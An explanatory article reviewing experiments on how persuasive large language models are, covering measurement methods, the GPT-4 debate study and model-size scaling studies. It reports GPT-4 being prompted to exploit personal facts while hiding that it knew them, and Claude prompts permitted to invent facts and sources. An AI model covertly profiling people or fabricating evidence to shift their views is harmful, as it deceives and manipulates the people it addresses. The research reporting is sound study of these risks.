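# How large experiments revised estimates of AI's power to persuade

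## How experiments measure persuasion

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, favour or do. Most of the systems used are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They can write an argument for almost any position and defend it in conversation. Scholars, governments and AI companies have warned that they could let a campaign or a foreign state manipulate public opinion on a large scale. From 2023 on, forecasts and small studies, including Salvi and colleagues' debate experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4, suggested that language models were, or soon would be, more persuasive than people, especially when they had information about the person they were addressing. Larger experiments later raised some estimates and lowered others.

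Watching chatbot users does not show how much an AI system changes what people think. Someone who asks a chatbot about immigration may already have been reconsidering the subject, and news from the same week may also change their mind.

Experiments measure persuasion by randomly assigning who sees the persuasive content. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) recruited 5,198 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Some chatted with an AI that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition, some watched a video of a teacher making the same case, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Because the assignment was random, the groups should start out alike in age, party and opinion, apart from chance differences. The persuasive effect is the difference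 in average opinion afterward between those who received the argument and those who did not.

Most studies record opinion on an agreement scale, and many do so twice. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 7,996 readers gave their stance on political propositions from 0 to 100 before and after reading a paragraph. Each reader saw five paragraphs, one of which was off-topic and served as the control. The control matters even when a study measures opinion beforehand. If average agreement rises from 50 to 56 among people who read an argument, and from 50 to 52 among people who read about gardening, the argument's effect is 4 points, because the other 2 would have occurred without it.

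Those 4 percentage points can mean either of two things. On a 0–100 scale, a percentage point is one step of agreement. On a yes-or-no item, it is one more supporter per hundred people, so if 44% of the control group and 48% of the treated group support a policy, the effect is 4 points. Everyone in a population can move 4 steps up the agreement scale while hardly anyone crosses from opposition to support. Chen and colleagues reported both kinds of result, averaging answers on a five-point scale and also counting any support as 1 and anything else as 0.

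To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely opinions are spread. If answers on a 0–100 scale have an SD of 25, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 SD. So is a shift of 0.25 points on a five-point scale with an SD of 1.25. But a 5-point shift equals more SDs in a group whose members already think alike.

### Measured change and rated persuasiveness

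A cheaper method is to show people a text and ask how persuasive it is, but their answers poorly predict how much the text changes people's opinions.

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people in Britain discuss a topic such as taxes on the rich with GPT-5, which was randomly assigned a side. Participants rated the model as more persuasive when it shared their view, but their opinions moved more when it did not. Some of that extra movement might have happened without the conversation, because people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, and the study had no comparison group that did not talk to the model. Even so, the study found no evidence that models rated as more persuasive changed people's opinions more.

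A correlation across people between their ratings of texts and their attitudes does not show which text is more persuasive. Defenders of ratings cite *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), which found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people found a message and the attitude they reported. But three readers might rate text A at 4, 6 and 8 out of 10 and move by 1, 3 and 5 points, while three others rate text B at 3, 5 and 7 and move by 2, 4 and 6. The correlation between rating and movement across the six readers is 0.83, yet text A has the higher average rating and text B moved its readers more.

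Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, participants in two pre-tests for *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* rated several messages as significantly more persuasive than a control message. But when the researchers measured people's intentions to follow health guidance, none of the four messages selected for this test consistently raised those intentions more than a standard public health notice did.

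Campaign professionals did no better than laypeople at predicting the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

Ratings of how persuasive a message seems can evidently carry some information. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) relied on such ratings and cites a randomized study of anti-vaping advertisements, in which the advertisements that viewers found more persuasive led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. But a forecast needs the size of the effect, and a score of 4 out of 5 cannot be converted into points of opinion change. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to OpenAI's early risk assessment of its o1 model, which relied on raters' impressions.

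Both measures still appear in the literature. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) preferred outcomes close to real changes in belief or behaviour and used ratings only when a study offered nothing else. Two of their 12 estimates are based on ratings.

### Why sample size matters

Random assignment makes groups alike only on average. Split 150 people into two groups of 75 and their opinions will differ a little before anyone has tried to persuade them. The standard error is the typical size of that accidental gap. For two groups of n people each it is

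SE = SD × √(2/n).

If responses have a standard deviation of 25 points, the estimated difference between two groups has a standard error of about 4.1 points with 75 people per group and about 1.1 points with 1,000 per group.

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error, since chance alone would produce so large a gap less than one time in twenty. Suppose an AI's arguments truly move people 3 points further than a human's. The small study reaches significance only when it estimates a difference of about 8 points or more. That will happen in roughly one attempt in nine, and those significant estimates will average about 10 points, more than three times the true difference. With 1,000 people per group, the threshold falls to 2.2 points. The study then reaches significance about three times in four, and its significant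 estimates average about 3.4 points.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this inflation the exaggeration ratio. It depends on the size of the true effect as much as on the sample size. Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people, large by the standards of psychology, in which the most attractive parents appeared to be 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter than other parents. Most known influences on the sex ratio at birth shift it by around 1 point. They calculate that if the true difference were a full point, a statistically significant result from that survey would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign about one time in five.

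Comparing two persuaders requires larger samples than comparing one persuader with none, because the differences are usually smaller. An argument may move people several points more than no argument would, while two versions of the same argument may differ by a single point. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors. With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 1-point difference that reliably takes 9,800 people in each group.

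Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, show how widely estimates from smaller samples can vary. During the 2016 US presidential campaign they ran 59 experiments on 34,000 people, comparing viewers of campaign advertisements with viewers of a car insurance advertisement. On average, the campaign advertisements moved a candidate's favourability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. Estimates from single experiments, which used weekly samples of 1,000 or 2,000 people, ranged from nearly −0.5 to 0.43 (the upper figure as corrected in *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*). If journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen one large positive effect and three negative ones, and theorists would have tried to explain what made those four advertisements different.

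Preregistration is a partial remedy. Researchers publicly file their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. This makes it harder to pick the most favorable comparison afterwards, but it doesn't fix a sample that is too small.

Measuring opinion beforehand makes estimates more precise. Most of the variation in final answers comes from people's starting opinions, which analysts can adjust for once they have measured them. If first and second answers correlate at 0.8, the standard error shrinks by 40%, so 75 people per group give the same precision as about 208 without the first measurement. Researchers used to worry that answering first would commit people to their answer or reveal the study's purpose. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs with and without a first measurement in six studies and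 found that it made estimates much more precise with little or no bias. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) repeated the comparison with 13,163 US adults in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. They largely agree, but found slightly smaller effects when people had answered before. If that carries over to AI experiments, before-and-after studies slightly understate persuasion.

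Dropout is harder to fix with a larger sample. If a chatbot irritates people who disagree with it and they quit the survey, those who remain will look persuaded. Careful researchers therefore check whether people leave the treated and control groups at different rates. In the 2016 advertising experiments, 42% of those who started did not finish, though Coppock and colleagues found no sign that the advertisements caused them to leave.

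### Receiving a message and accepting it

All of these measurements concern people who have received the message. In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller split persuasion into two steps, in which a person must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Outside a study, most political messages fail at the first step because people skip the advertisement, throw away the leaflet or close the chat window.

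A paid survey nearly guarantees reception, because watching or reading is part of the task. Researchers call this forced exposure. In the 2016 experiments, between 91% and 96% of people assigned to a campaign advertisement reported having seen one, compared with 2% to 4% of the control group. Forced exposure is a sensible way to study acceptance, but Chen and colleagues argue that nearly all research on AI and political persuasion has studied only that.

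A conversation's effect on the people who have it can be much larger than its average effect on everyone invited. Suppose talking to a chatbot moves people by 5 points on a 0–100 scale, and a campaign invites voters to do so. If one in twenty accepts, average opinion among those invited moves by a quarter of a point. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not people receive it. It measures the consequences of the campaign, while the 5-point effect measures the strength of the arguments.

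### The human yardstick

Human persuaders have small effects in elections, so they are a low benchmark for AI. Coppock and colleagues measured an effect of 0.049 points, equivalent to about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale, when people were made to watch advertisements and were surveyed directly afterward. The same advertisements shifted voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points (a measure of people changing sides), which is not distinguishable from zero.

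Field experiments, which randomize real campaign contact among real voters, produce even lower estimates. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled earlier experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising and added nine of their own. In the earlier experiments, contact in the last two months before a general election had a pooled effect on candidate choice of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Their best guess is that a campaign persuades one in 800 of the voters it contacts, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175. Voters missing the message can explain little of this, because Kalla and Broockman estimated the effect on voters the campaign had actually reached where the data allowed, and in their own studies canvassers had talked to those voters at the door. Coppock, Green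 and Porter (2022) likewise found only a small effect on vote share from digital advertisements shown more than 1.1 million times.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the autumn of an election year voters have heard the arguments and can infer most of what they want to know from the party label. Persuasion works better when there is no label. In ballot measure campaigns, where people vote on a policy, the pooled effect was 3.2 percentage points. Most experiments with AI also measure views on policies, often ones participants have heard little argument about recently, so their results are better compared with the ballot measure figure than with the figure of one voter in 800. The safest comparison puts human and machine persuaders in the same experiment, on the same issue, with the same control group.

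## The 2024 debate study of GPT-4 with personal information

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) matched 900 people in the United States with either another person or GPT-4 for live debates, and gave some of the opponents six facts about the person they were debating. GPT-4 with those facts was more persuasive than human opponents. The study first circulated as a preprint in March 2024 and appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2025. In September 2026 the researchers corrected a calculation, which removed the statistical support for a second claim, that GPT-4 was more persuasive with the facts than without them.

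### How the debates worked

Participants came from Prolific and began by reporting their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the software randomly assigned everyone who had finished to an opponent, a debate question and a side. The 30 questions covered subjects such as school uniforms, the death penalty and military aid to Ukraine.

The written debates lasted about ten minutes. Participants had one minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, before they knew which side they would argue. They then had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterwards they rated their agreement again and guessed whether they had faced a person or an AI.

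GPT-4 had to keep each contribution to one or two sentences. The preprint *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) includes the full prompts. For the debates with personal information, the researchers listed the six facts, marked political orientation as important, and told the model to use the facts to argue persuasively without revealing that it knew them. Human opponents in the corresponding group saw the same six facts about the person they were debating.

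The researchers also sorted the questions into three sets by how strongly people felt about them. With two kinds of opponent and two levels of information, this made 12 combinations. Each had 50 debates, for a total of 600. Half of the debates were between two people and half were between a person and GPT-4, so the study had 900 participants.

The comparisons use fewer people than that, 750 in total. The 150 ordinary debates between two people contribute 300, because both people count. The debates in which one person had facts about the other contribute 150, because the analysis includes only the person whose opponent had the facts. The debates against each of the two versions of GPT-4 contribute another 150.

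The researchers reversed the answers of people who had argued in favour, so that a higher number always meant a view closer to the opponent's. Someone who argued for school uniforms and went from 4 to 3 counts as moving from 2 to 3. They then compared the odds of ending above any given point on this scale, adjusting for where people started. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 60% chance equals odds of 1.5 to 1.

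| Opponent | People analysed | Odds of higher agreement with the opponent, relative to a human without personal facts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human without personal facts | 300 | (baseline) | |
| Human with personal facts | 150 | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal facts | 150 | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal facts | 150 | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

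Only GPT-4 with personal facts was detectably more persuasive than human debaters without them. The data do not show whether GPT-4 without the facts was more or less persuasive than those debaters, or whether having the facts made people more or less persuasive.

### What "64.4% of the time" means

Salvi and colleagues express their main result in two ways in their abstract. GPT-4 with personal facts raised the odds of higher agreement by 81.2%, and it was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. The second figure follows from the first, because raising even odds by 81.2% gives 1.812 to 1, and 1.812 / (1.812 + 1) = 64.4%. Converted the same way, the confidence interval is roughly 56% to 72%, where 50% would mean no difference.

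The percentage compares two people who started with the same opinion, one who debated a version of GPT-4 that had personal facts about them and one who debated a human. Ties, in which both people give the same final answer, are common on a five-point scale. If 50 of 100 such pairs tied, and the person who debated GPT-4 ended closer to their opponent's side in 32 of the other 50, GPT-4 would have been more persuasive in 64% of the untied pairs but only 32% of all pairs.

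GPT-4 did not necessarily persuade 32 people, either. In some of those pairs, the person who debated GPT-4 may have kept the same opinion while the person who debated a human moved further from their opponent's position.

The conversion is exact for a yes-or-no outcome but gives a slightly high figure for a five-point scale. If the people who debated humans were spread evenly over the five answers, the same increase in odds would put GPT-4 ahead in about 62% of untied pairs.

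News reports often left out these details. The publisher Springer Nature wrote in a press release, which Scimex published as *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time, and two paragraphs later that it was "64.4% more persuasive". The second statement is wrong because the study did not find that GPT-4 moved opinions 64.4% further. Gizmodo's *AI Can Beat You in a Debate* repeated the error and added that GPT-4 "reliably wins debates".

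The increase in odds was also mistaken for an increase in probability. Ticong (2025), in *‘Fascinating and Terrifying’*, wrote that personal information made the AI 81% more likely to shift opinions. If, for example, 40% of people who debate a human end up above the midpoint of the scale, raising the odds by 81.2% brings that share to 55%, which makes the outcome 37% more likely.

Some reporters were more careful. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*, explained that the 64.4% excludes ties, although Salvi called the result "a landslide" when speaking to him. Davis (2025), in the Guardian article *AI can be more persuasive than humans in debates, study finds*, wrote that AI can do as well as humans, if not better, which is a fair summary of the results for both versions of GPT-4.

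### How far opinions moved

In a simpler analysis, people who debated GPT-4 when it had personal facts about them shifted 0.36 points more toward their opponent's side on the five-point scale than people who debated another person (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.60). On a 0–100 scale, that would be 9 points, with an interval from 3 to 15.

Most of this gap arose because people hardened their views when they debated a human. In the preprint's raw averages, they moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's side, while people who debated GPT-4 when it had personal information about them moved 0.14 points toward its side. Responses in the GPT-4 group had a standard deviation of 1.18, so the standard error of that average is about 0.1, and the 0.14 is not distinguishable from zero.

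Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves, because they wrote arguments for their own side before reading any from the other. If so, human opponents may also have been persuasive, but not enough to offset this effect. The study could not test this because it had no control group of people who wrote an argument and received no reply. It can show that one persuader did better than another, but not how much either changed opinions compared with having no opponent.

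The random assignment of sides makes the study's measure of persuasion harder to interpret. A participant who supported school uniforms might have to argue against them while the opponent argued for them. If that participant ended the debate supporting uniforms more strongly, the analysis counted it as a success for the opponent. The averages therefore combine people who changed their minds with people who became surer of what they already thought.

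### Whether the personal facts helped

GPT-4 did significantly better than human opponents only when it had personal information. That alone is weak evidence that the information mattered, because chance differences between two estimates can make one statistically significant and the other not. Testing whether the information mattered requires comparing the two versions of GPT-4 with each other.

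Both the preprint and the original journal article reported that this comparison was significant, with P = 0.04, just under the threshold of 0.05. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) re-ran the analysis in *Author Correction* and found P = 0.07. They estimate that the personal information raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7% (95% confidence interval: −2.9% to +127.6%). They now urge caution in attributing the advantage to personalization alone, since GPT-4 may be persuasive in general.

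The estimate still suggests a benefit, and the study could easily have missed one. With 150 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of reaching significance only if personal information raised the odds by about 84%. Later experiments with much larger groups found that personalization helped only a little.

The correction did not change another claim, that GPT-4 used the facts more effectively than people did. Having the facts multiplied GPT-4's odds by 1.487 and human opponents' odds by 0.843, a ratio of 1.76. Combining the published confidence intervals gives a range of roughly 1.0 to 3.1 for that ratio, and 1.0 would mean no difference, so this evidence is also borderline. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that the human debaters also had to read the facts and work out how to use them without any extra time.

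It is unclear how GPT-4 used the personal information. Its writing style was almost identical with and without the information, and the authors suggest that it chose different arguments instead. Salvi gave Dolan the example of universal basic income, which GPT-4 presented to Republicans as a source of growth and innovation and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality. The study did not test whether arguments tailored in this way were more persuasive.

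The stronger claim had circulated for more than two years before the correction. In *AI's new power of persuasion*, an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where the study began, co-author Robert West called the technology "Cambridge Analytica on steroids", after the consultancy notorious for using Facebook data in political campaigns. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, logged the study in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Language Models Proven More Persuasive Than Humans in Online Debates* (2024) describes language models as significantly more persuasive than humans, "especially" with personal data, although even the preprint had found no significant advantage without such data.

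### Preprint and journal article

The journal article's headline comparison uses the same 450 people as the preprint's, 300 who debated a human and 150 who debated GPT-4 with personal facts, so it is not an independent replication. GPT-4 with personal facts raised the odds by an estimated 81.7% in the preprint and 81.2% in the article. The article added 80 people to the preprint's 820, all in 40 debates where one person had facts about the other. Their results changed the estimate for that group from −17.4% to −15.7%.

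The comparison is also fairly imprecise. Only an estimate of about +44% or more could have been statistically significant, so 81.2% may well be exaggerated.

The results for different kinds of question are less precise still. On the questions about which people supposedly felt most strongly, GPT-4 with personal facts had an estimated advantage of 64.2% (confidence interval −14.7% to +216.1%). That is not reliably lower than 81.2%, so it is weak evidence for Gizmodo's conclusion that GPT-4 struggled more with entrenched opinions. In the analysis the researchers originally preregistered, which left out humans with personal facts, the advantage was significant in all three sets of questions.

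The sets are also a poor guide to how controversial a subject is. The researchers built them from the ratings of 60 online workers, and the preprint lists abortion and the death penalty as low-strength questions and school uniforms as a high-strength one. Salvi and colleagues found that the sets correlated very poorly with how strongly the debaters felt.

### Recognizing the AI

About three in four people who debated GPT-4 correctly identified it as an AI, while people who debated a human guessed no better than chance. Participants who thought they had faced an AI had 37.4% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 83.3%).

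Salvi and colleagues offer two explanations. People may find it easier to concede a point when no person is on the other side, or they may have inferred from a good argument that a machine wrote it. When the researchers adjusted for participants' guesses, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal facts fell only from 81.2% to 70.2%. But participants guessed after the debate, which could have influenced their answer, so the adjustment can't reliably separate the two explanations.

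Later experiments support the first one. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more open to its position, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind. Some of GPT-4's advantage in the debates may therefore have come from participants recognizing that it was an AI, and a bot that passed for human might lose that part of the advantage.

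### The human opponents

The study's human opponents were ordinary Prolific workers. They earned about $3.15 for a task that typically took 16 minutes. The instructions asked them to be as persuasive as possible, but their pay did not depend on how persuasive they were. Salvi and colleagues name the sample as one of four main limitations, because people on Prolific differ from the wider population and may not represent the full range of human persuasive skill. They suggest testing competitive debaters and campaigners. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later tested elite debaters and professional canvassers.

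Another limitation is that people often had to defend positions they didn't hold, which may have weakened their arguments. The researchers found no significant relationship between an opponent's real opinion and how persuasive that opponent was. When they repeated the analysis using only opponents who agreed with their assigned side, GPT-4 with personal facts still did better, with odds 122.8% higher (confidence interval 6.2% to 367.3%). This makes it less likely that insincerity explains the whole result, but the interval is so wide that the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

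The time limits were a third concern, because four minutes is little time for a person to think of an argument and type it, but plenty for a model that writes in seconds. A person with an hour, or with some knowledge of the subject, might have done better.

The authors are also concerned about the setting, because anonymous strangers took turns under formal debate rules, whereas most online arguments have no fixed stages and often involve people who know something about each other. They call their study a proof of concept and leave open how persuasive GPT-4 would be in other settings. In Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025), the computer scientist David Losada questioned whether a real persuader could obtain facts such as ethnicity or political affiliation. Josep Curto, another outside expert, wanted tests of other models and of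 chatbots that gather information about users on their own, which Curto considers more common.

The study also did not measure how long the changes lasted. Participants gave their opinion in the exit survey after the debate, and the researchers did not survey them again.

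## Whether larger models write more persuasive messages

The debate experiment tested only GPT-4, so it could not show whether larger models would be more persuasive. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Language models improve fairly predictably on many tasks as they get larger. If persuasion followed the same pattern, each new generation would persuade more people than the last.

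### Anthropic's comparison of Claude models

Early evidence that larger models write more persuasive messages came from *Measuring model persuasiveness*, which the AI company Anthropic published in April 2024. It compared five versions of Anthropic's model, Claude. Three were the most capable models of their generations (Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus), and two were smaller and cheaper (Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku). Each wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on 28 topics, such as whether emotional AI companions need regulation. Anthropic chose topics with little public debate because it expected opinions on them to be easier to change. Three people also wrote an argument for each claim, competing for a bonus.

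Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated their support again. The study had 3,832 participants, and three of them read each argument. Every model wrote arguments using four prompts, and Anthropic averaged the results. The prompt that allowed the model to invent facts and sources produced the most persuasive arguments overall.

Among both the larger and the smaller models, newer versions were more persuasive. Human arguments were the most persuasive on average, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus's arguments was not statistically significant. The Axios headline *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024) was broader than this result, which concerned one model and did not establish that it was as persuasive as people.

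Chen and colleagues accept that Anthropic measured real changes of opinion, but they object to the design, which they found unclear. Repeat participants were much more common among the readers of human arguments than among the readers of AI arguments. Anthropic also averaged over all claims instead of comparing human and AI arguments for the same claim. If one group of readers happened to see more claims on which people change their minds easily, the arguments it read would look more persuasive than they were.

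The control condition also has a weakness. Anthropic showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found that they hardly changed their answers. But answers about AI companions may drift between two ratings even without a persuasive message, and this control would miss that drift. The drift should largely cancel out when comparing one Claude model with another.

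A bigger problem is that comparing model generations cannot separate the effect of size from that of other changes. Anthropic wrote that models become more persuasive as they get "larger and more capable", but it has not disclosed how large Claude 3 Opus is, and a new generation usually brings new training data and methods as well.

### The 24-model experiment

On the day Anthropic published its results, a group based mainly at the University of Oxford began collecting data for a much larger, preregistered experiment. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) compared messages from 24 models in a sample of 25,982 US adults.

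Twenty-two of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. They came from five families (Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon) and ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then among the most capable models available. Their sizes are secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each, a deliberately low figure given unconfirmed reports that GPT-4 has about 1.7 trillion.

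The open models had only learned to predict text and were poor at following instructions. Models normally learn this skill in post-training, which differs between companies. To keep those differences from distorting the comparison, the researchers trained all 22 models on the same 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. In a pilot with 2,325 people, they had tried three such sets of examples on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They found no significant difference in persuasiveness among the three resulting models, or between them and Meta's own post-trained version.

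Each model then wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of 10 issues, for a total of 720. The positions they argued for included tighter border restrictions, abolishing the electoral college and privatizing more of veterans' healthcare. As a benchmark, the researchers used one human-written message per issue from an earlier study, where it had proved persuasive.

Three-quarters of participants read a message from a model, 5% read a human one and 20% read nothing. All then answered four questions about the issue on a 0–100 scale. The AI messages had an average effect of 5.77 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.07 to 7.48). None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

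These points are steps on a scale of agreement, and the experiment did not measure how anyone would vote. Bocconi University, where co-author Paul Röttger works, blurred this distinction in an article about the study, which noted that a 5-point swing across millions of voters can decide elections.

### What the logarithmic slope means

Larger models were more persuasive on average. The researchers described the relationship with the equation

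persuasive effect = a + 1.26 × ln(parameters),

where *a* is a constant and ln is the natural logarithm. A logarithm rises by the same amount whenever a number is multiplied by the same factor. Doubling a number adds 0.69 to its natural logarithm, so doubling a model's size adds 1.26 × 0.69 = 0.87 points of persuasion. This holds whether the model grows from 1 to 2 billion parameters or from 100 to 200 billion. A tenfold increase adds 2.30 to the logarithm and therefore 2.9 points to the effect (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.3).

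| Growth in size | Parameters added | Gain in persuasion | Gain per billion parameters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 7 billion | 6.3 billion | 2.9 points | 0.46 points |
| 7 to 70 billion | 63 billion | 2.9 points | 0.046 points |
| 70 to 700 billion | 630 billion | 2.9 points | 0.0046 points |

The gain from each added parameter shrinks quickly as models grow, but every doubling in size adds the same amount. If developers added 10 billion parameters a year, the yearly gains would soon be negligible. If they doubled the size of their models every year, the equation would give another 0.87 points each year. Each doubling would cost more than the last, but the logarithmic curve has no upper limit.

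Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the average effect of 5.77 points to a model of average size in their sample, 37.9 billion parameters. That size is the ordinary mean of the 24 sizes, and the two assumed values of 300 billion pull it upward. But the analysis centred on the mean of the logarithms, which corresponds to about 6 billion parameters. If 5.77 points is the effect at that size, the equation gives about 10.7 points at 300 billion. This fits better with the maximum of about 12 points that the researchers thought such messages could reach without special training.

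The slope varied between issues, with a standard deviation of 0.87 around the average of 1.26. Messages about affirmative action had small effects, and model size made little difference. On veterans' healthcare, both the effects and the gains from size were larger. The researchers point out that the gains may be similar in proportion. If doubling a model's size adds 1 point where messages are very persuasive and half a point where they are less so, the relative improvement could be the same.

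### Why the researchers expected a ceiling

Hackenburg and colleagues nevertheless expected the gains to run out soon, because larger models seemed to be more persuasive only in that their messages were more often legible, on the assigned issue and on the assigned side. They gave each message one mark for each of these three qualities. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand. GPT-4's scores matched theirs 96% of the time, so they used it to score the full set.

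They called the result task completion, and it varied widely among the smaller models. Models that averaged 2 marks or fewer had no estimated persuasive effect, while the effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. When the researchers adjusted for task completion, the association between model size and persuasiveness shrank toward zero and was no longer statistically significant. None of the other features they measured, including length, readability and emotional or moral language, significantly predicted persuasiveness.

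A very small model may wander off the subject or argue for the wrong side, and making it larger helps to fix this. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already scored full marks for staying on the subject and arguing for the right side, so a larger model could not score higher.

This explanation is uncertain because the analysis was not preregistered and the researchers did not assign task completion at random. They acknowledge that task completion may only accompany some other quality that makes messages persuasive. The measure is also crude, because a passable argument and a brilliant one both get 3 marks. A model with full marks can't become more persuasive by staying on topic, but it might by choosing better evidence or anticipating objections. Task completion also doesn't easily explain Anthropic's trend, since even Claude 1.3 could presumably write a coherent argument on a set subject.

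The version of the study published in *PNAS* in March 2025 included another argument for a ceiling. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared five curves and found that the best fit was a log-logistic curve, which levels off at an upper limit. The researchers extended this curve beyond the data and estimated that, compared with a model with 300 billion parameters, one with 3 trillion would be less than 1 point more persuasive and one with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive. The original logarithmic equation gives gains of 2.9 and 5.8 points for the same increases.

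The experiment doesn't provide strong grounds for choosing between these forecasts. On one standard measure of fit, the log-logistic curve had a moderate to substantial advantage. But when the researchers left out each model in turn and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve and 1.47 for the logarithmic one. In the preregistered type of analysis, they also found no evidence that letting the logarithmic line bend improved its fit. The case for levelling off is stronger if GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus really have about 1.7 trillion parameters, because a much larger increase in size would then have brought a smaller return in persuasiveness.

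Hackenburg and colleagues reported the same main estimates, 5.77 and 1.26, in the preprint and the journal article, but made their claims more cautious in the article. The new title dropped "log scaling law" and specified single messages. The preprint described an "imminent ceiling" on the returns to size, which the article raises only as a possibility. The preprint also stated that task completion "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models, while the published abstract calls it a "potential mediator".

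### Small models against the largest

Direct comparisons between models also test the equation. Going from 7 to 300 billion parameters, a 43-fold increase, should add about 4.7 points. Yet neither GPT-4-Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Llama-2-13B performed similarly to them.

The models may have differed in persuasiveness even where the experiment found no significant difference, especially since the small ones had few readers. Each of the 14 smallest models was assigned about 350 readers, and each of the two largest about 2,400. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, the estimated difference between a small model and a large one would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, ignoring variation between individual messages. The experiment would then detect a true gap of 4.7 points about nine times in ten,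 but a gap of 2 points only about three times in ten. Qwen1.5-7B was therefore probably closer to the largest models than the equation implies, but it could easily have been a couple of points behind.

One close result between a small model and a larger one is also compatible with a correct estimate of the average effect of size. Models of the same size differ in persuasiveness, and among 14 small models a few are likely to do well partly by luck. The comparisons are better evidence about access to persuasive AI. Someone who wants to produce political messages can choose the best small model, and the pilot suggests that 10,000 publicly available training examples are enough to prepare it. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that more people may be able to run AI influence campaigns than previously thought.

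The experiment also could not fully separate the effects of size and post-training among the largest models. The researchers gave the open models identical post-training, but OpenAI and Anthropic had applied their own methods to GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. If those methods had made the two models less persuasive, the experiment would understate the benefit of size. Hackenburg and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because both models readily wrote the political messages. But post-training can have a large effect. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), two versions of one model with the same size but different post-training differed in persuasiveness by more than the institute would expect from a hundredfold increase in training computation.

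### Which messages and models the result covers

The 24-model experiment tested single messages of about 200 words on US policy issues, written by models from 2024 or earlier. The models had no information about their readers, and the researchers had not trained them to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such training could raise the ceiling of roughly 12 points even if the benefit of increasing model size stayed the same. The participants, recruited through Prolific, were disproportionately liberal, Democratic and female. If these groups are easier to persuade, the estimated effects would all be too high, but the relationship between size and persuasiveness would not necessarily change.

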